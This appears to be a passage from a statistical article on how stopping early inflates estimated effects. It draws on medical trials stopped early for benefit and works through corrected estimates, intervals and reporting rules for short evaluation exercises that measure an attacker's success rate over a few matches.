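### Drug trials that stopped early for benefit

Medical trials provide evidence of how large the exaggeration is in practice, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010), known as STOPIT-2, compared 91 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 that had not, across 63 medical questions. Reviewers who had not seen the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

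The relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. Averaged across questions, the relative risk in trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the other trials of the same question. If a drug cut the risk by 20% in the other trials, it would typically appear to cut it by about 43% in the trials stopped early.

The gap was widest in trials with few outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 when the stopped trials had recorded fewer than 200 events and 0.88 when they had recorded more than 500. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the number of events.

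Several statisticians objected that much of the gap comes from the comparison itself. A trial stops early because its results look good, so the stopped group is bound to look better. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor (2010), in a letter headed *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, likened the comparison to a trial that assigns patients to the treatment group after seeing that they have recovered.

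The table above illustrates their point. Every attacker in it has a true rate of 50%, but exercises with a claim average 65% and those without one average 35%. This 30-point gap is about twice the real exaggeration of about 15 points, because the lucky exercises are missing from the comparison group.

That loss was probably smaller in the medical data. Only 55 of the 424 comparison trials reported a planned stopping rule, so many of the others may never have had the chance to stop early. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori, replying for the study group, pointed to a second comparison, which compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, and gave a ratio of 0.85. This probably understates the exaggeration, because the stopped trials are part of the group they are compared with. The true ratio may well lie between the results of the two comparisons.

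The critics did not deny that trials stopped early for benefit tend to overestimate the treatment's effect. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming called the bias modest and easy to correct, and worried more about whether it was ethical to withhold a good treatment to get a better estimate. Live exercises have no patients waiting for treatment, so the case for stopping them early rests mainly on cost.

A simulation avoids the dispute about comparison groups because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and picked out those that would have stopped at a single interim look. Of these, 89% overestimated the benefit. The median observed reduction in risk was 55%, compared with a median true reduction of 39%. The treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of the stopped trials, so the estimated effects were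 usually in the right direction but too large.

These figures depend on the mix of good and useless drugs that Liu and Garrison assumed. They also found that keeping the overestimate below 5 percentage points required about 250 events. That number doesn't apply directly to an exercise, but 17 matches are a very small sample for estimating a rate.

### Correcting the observed rate

A design with two looks is small enough for evaluators to correct the success rate by hand. Suppose they look after 8 matches and make the claim if the attacker has at least 5 wins. Otherwise they run all 17 matches and make the claim if the attacker has at least 7 wins. This design has a false-alarm rate of 4.2% and 84% power.

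If the true rate is 50%, the exercise stops at the first look 36% of the time, with an average observed rate of 69%. When it continues, the final rate averages 45%. After a poor start, nine more matches pull the rate back towards the truth, but after a very good start there are no more matches to do so. For a true rate p, the overall result is

average observed rate = p + (9/17) × 35 × p⁵(1 − p)⁴

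The second term is the bias. The fraction 9/17 is the share of matches that come after the first look, and the rest of the term measures how far the poor starts fall short of p. At 50%, the bias is 3.6 percentage points.

Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, describe a correction that subtracts this bias. The difficulty is that the bias depends on the true rate, which nobody knows, so the evaluators look for a rate that is consistent with its own bias:

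1. The attacker wins 5 of the first 8 matches, and the exercise stops with an observed rate of 62.5%.
2. The evaluators try a true rate of 60%. The formula gives an average observed rate of 63.7%, which is too high.
3. They try 59% and get 62.7%, which is still slightly too high.
4. At 58.7% the average is 62.5%, so the bias-adjusted estimate is about 59%.

A median-unbiased estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. To find one, the evaluators first rank every possible outcome by the strength of its evidence against the threshold rate. The usual ranking goes by stage: a claim at the first look beats anything at the second, and within a look more wins beat fewer. They then find the true rate at which a stronger outcome than the observed one is as likely as a weaker one. (Wins are whole numbers, so the calculation here counts half the probability of the observed outcome on each side.)

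An estimate can also be unbiased, meaning exactly right on average. The success rate over the first 8 matches is unbiased because the exercise cannot stop before then, but it ignores the later matches. Averaging that rate over every order of wins and losses that could have produced the final record gives the unbiased estimate with the least variance. If the attacker finishes with 7 wins in 17 matches, there are 17,172 such orders, and the estimate is 38%.

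All three corrections take into account every way the exercise could have gone. A conditional correction uses only the possible exercises that end at the same look as the actual one. Its estimate is the true success rate at which the average observed rate across those exercises would equal the rate actually observed.

| Record | Observed | Bias-adjusted | Median-unbiased | Unbiased | Conditional |
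|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wins in 8 | 62.5% | 59% | 62% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 6 wins in 8 | 75% | 73% | 74% | 75% | 68% |
| 7 wins in 17 | 41% | 39% | 41% | 38% | 45% |

The unbiased method does not change the success rate of an exercise that stops at the first look. It balances the high rates after early stops by lowering the rates of exercises that continued, even though those were already too low on average. It therefore does little to help someone who has run only one exercise and stopped it after 8 matches.

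The conditional method addresses that complaint but is unstable. The exercise stops at the first look only if the attacker has at least five wins, so the average number of wins among exercises that stop there is above five for any true success rate greater than zero. The correction therefore lowers the estimated rate to zero for an attacker that has just won five matches, which is absurd.

The choice of method matters in larger trials too. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The trial had narrowly missed its stopping boundary at the first look and continued. Before correction, relief was 13.7 percentage points more common with the extract than with a placebo. Corrections based on every possible ending gave 12.8 to 13.4 points, while two conditional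 corrections, based only on the ending that occurred, gave 17.2 and 19.1.

Robertson and colleagues slightly prefer conditional estimates but note that statisticians have not agreed. They advise naming one corrected estimate as the main one beforehand and reporting it next to the ordinary one. For an exercise this short, the bias-adjusted estimate seems the most sensible choice.

None of these methods helps after four wins in four matches. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the bias-adjusted, median-unbiased and unbiased estimates are all 100%. The conditional method cannot give a useful estimate, because four straight wins is the only record that stops an exercise after match 4. In another reply to STOPIT-2, Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes recommended using evidence from other studies to shrink implausibly large results towards more likely values. With the two priors from the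 earlier section, the posterior average after four straight wins is 83% for the uniform prior and 43% for the sceptical one. Because the estimate depends so much on the prior, the evaluators should put more weight on an interval than on any single figure.

### How wide is the interval?

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unreliable after early looks at the data. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two replacements for designs with planned looks.

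The first, an exact interval, ranks outcomes by stage, as the median-unbiased estimate does. It contains every true rate under which the observed outcome would not be surprisingly high or low. After 5 wins in 8 in the two-look design, it runs from 24% to 91%, the same as the ordinary exact interval, because the exercise could not have stopped earlier.

The second, a repeated confidence interval, keeps every rate that the stopping rule itself would not have rejected at that look. With normally distributed data, it is

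estimate ± cut-off at this look / √information

where the cut-off is the stricter one that the sequential test uses. For a few matches, a simple cautious version divides the 5% error equally between the two looks and calculates an exact 97.5% interval at each. After 5 wins in 8, it runs from 21% to 93%. It is valid at both looks even if the evaluators ignore the stopping rule, which makes it useful for a committee that may decide to continue.

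Evaluators without a schedule can read off a confidence sequence at the moment they stop. The version that spreads its bets evenly over all rates gives:

| Record | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|
| 4 wins in 4 | 32% to 100% |
| 4 wins in 5 | 21% to nearly 100% |
| 5 wins in 8 | 18% to 95% |
| 8 wins in 17 | 17% to 79% |
| 1 win in 8 | almost 0% to 62% |

After 5 wins in 8, this interval includes 20%, even though the two-look design supports a rule-in claim. The two results are compatible because the confidence sequence also allows for looks that the two-look design doesn't include, but reporting both without explanation would confuse readers. Evaluators should choose the interval and the stopping rule together, so that the interval excludes 20% whenever the rule supports a claim.

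### When to play on for precision

If the decision depends only on whether the success rate is above 20%, the evaluators can stop as soon as they can claim that it is, and accept a wide interval. More matches are useful when the decision also depends on how high the rate is. For example, a developer might restrict access to a model that wins over 20% of its matches but not release it at all if it wins over half. If the interval runs from 32% to 100%, the developer can't yet tell whether to release the model.

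Thirteen more matches may also leave the success rate uncertain. If a planned exercise of 17 matches ends with 8 wins, the ordinary exact interval runs from 23% to 72%. Narrowing it to about 10 percentage points either side of 50% would take roughly 96 matches. Halving the width takes about four times as many matches, because precision increases with the square root of the number of matches.

At the hypothetical prices used earlier, playing the 13 matches left after a stop at match 4 costs $6,500 if the teams' days are already paid for and $162,500 if the organisers could have cancelled them. Spending $6,500 is probably worthwhile even for a modest gain in precision, but spending $162,500 makes sense only if a narrower interval could change an important decision.

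Evaluators who expect to need a better estimate could write into the rule that every claim is followed by eight more matches, which they also analyse separately. The original claim stands whatever happens in these extra matches. Their success rate is unbiased because nobody selected them for their results. If an attacker wins its first four matches and then four of the next eight, the success rate is 50% in the extra matches and 67% over all 12. The interval from eight matches alone is very wide, at 16% to 84%, and Robertson and colleagues warn that discarding the earlier data is wasteful, so the evaluators should report both rates.

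### What to publish

Medical researchers rarely correct their estimates for early stopping. Of the 46 early-stopped trials in the review by Stevely and colleagues, three disclosed a correction for bias, according to Robertson and colleagues. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 425 articles on two-stage trials without a comparison group, of which 2% gave an adjusted interval. Researchers often omit even basic facts about the design. For 47 of the 91 stopped trials in STOPIT-2, they did not report how many interim looks they had planned.

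The FDA draft on adaptive trials asks companies to plan their corrected estimates and intervals in advance. An exercise has so little data that its evaluators can go further and publish nearly everything in a page:

- the stopping rule, with its cut-offs, maximum length and error rates, and proof that it dates from before the first match
- every look at the results, including those that changed nothing, and who took it
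- the number of matches planned, played, halted and cancelled, with reasons
- the result of each match in order, with the defending team and scenario
- the observed rate, the corrected rate and the interval, with the method for each
- any matches that finished after the decision to stop, and the result with and without them

Reporting the results in order lets an outsider replay the stopping rule. Suppose evaluators using the likelihood-ratio rule report a win, a loss and then three wins. Starting from 1, a reader multiplies by 2.5 for each win and 0.625 for each loss, and gets 2.5, 1.6, 3.9, 9.8 and 24.4. The evidence first passes 20 at match 5, so the exercise stopped when the rule said it should. The observed rate is 80%. Under this rule, the loss could have come in any of the first four matches, but not the fifth. The attacker wins the first match in three of those four possible orders,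 so the unbiased estimate is 75%. The confidence sequence runs from 21% to nearly 100%. The organisers cancelled 12 matches.

Li and colleagues propose a similar release for poker programs. In their simulation of people who stopped at the first favourable result, recalculating a valid interval at the reported stopping point overturned almost all the false claims. Recalculating can't detect a match that the evaluators left out, so someone outside the team should hold the original schedule.
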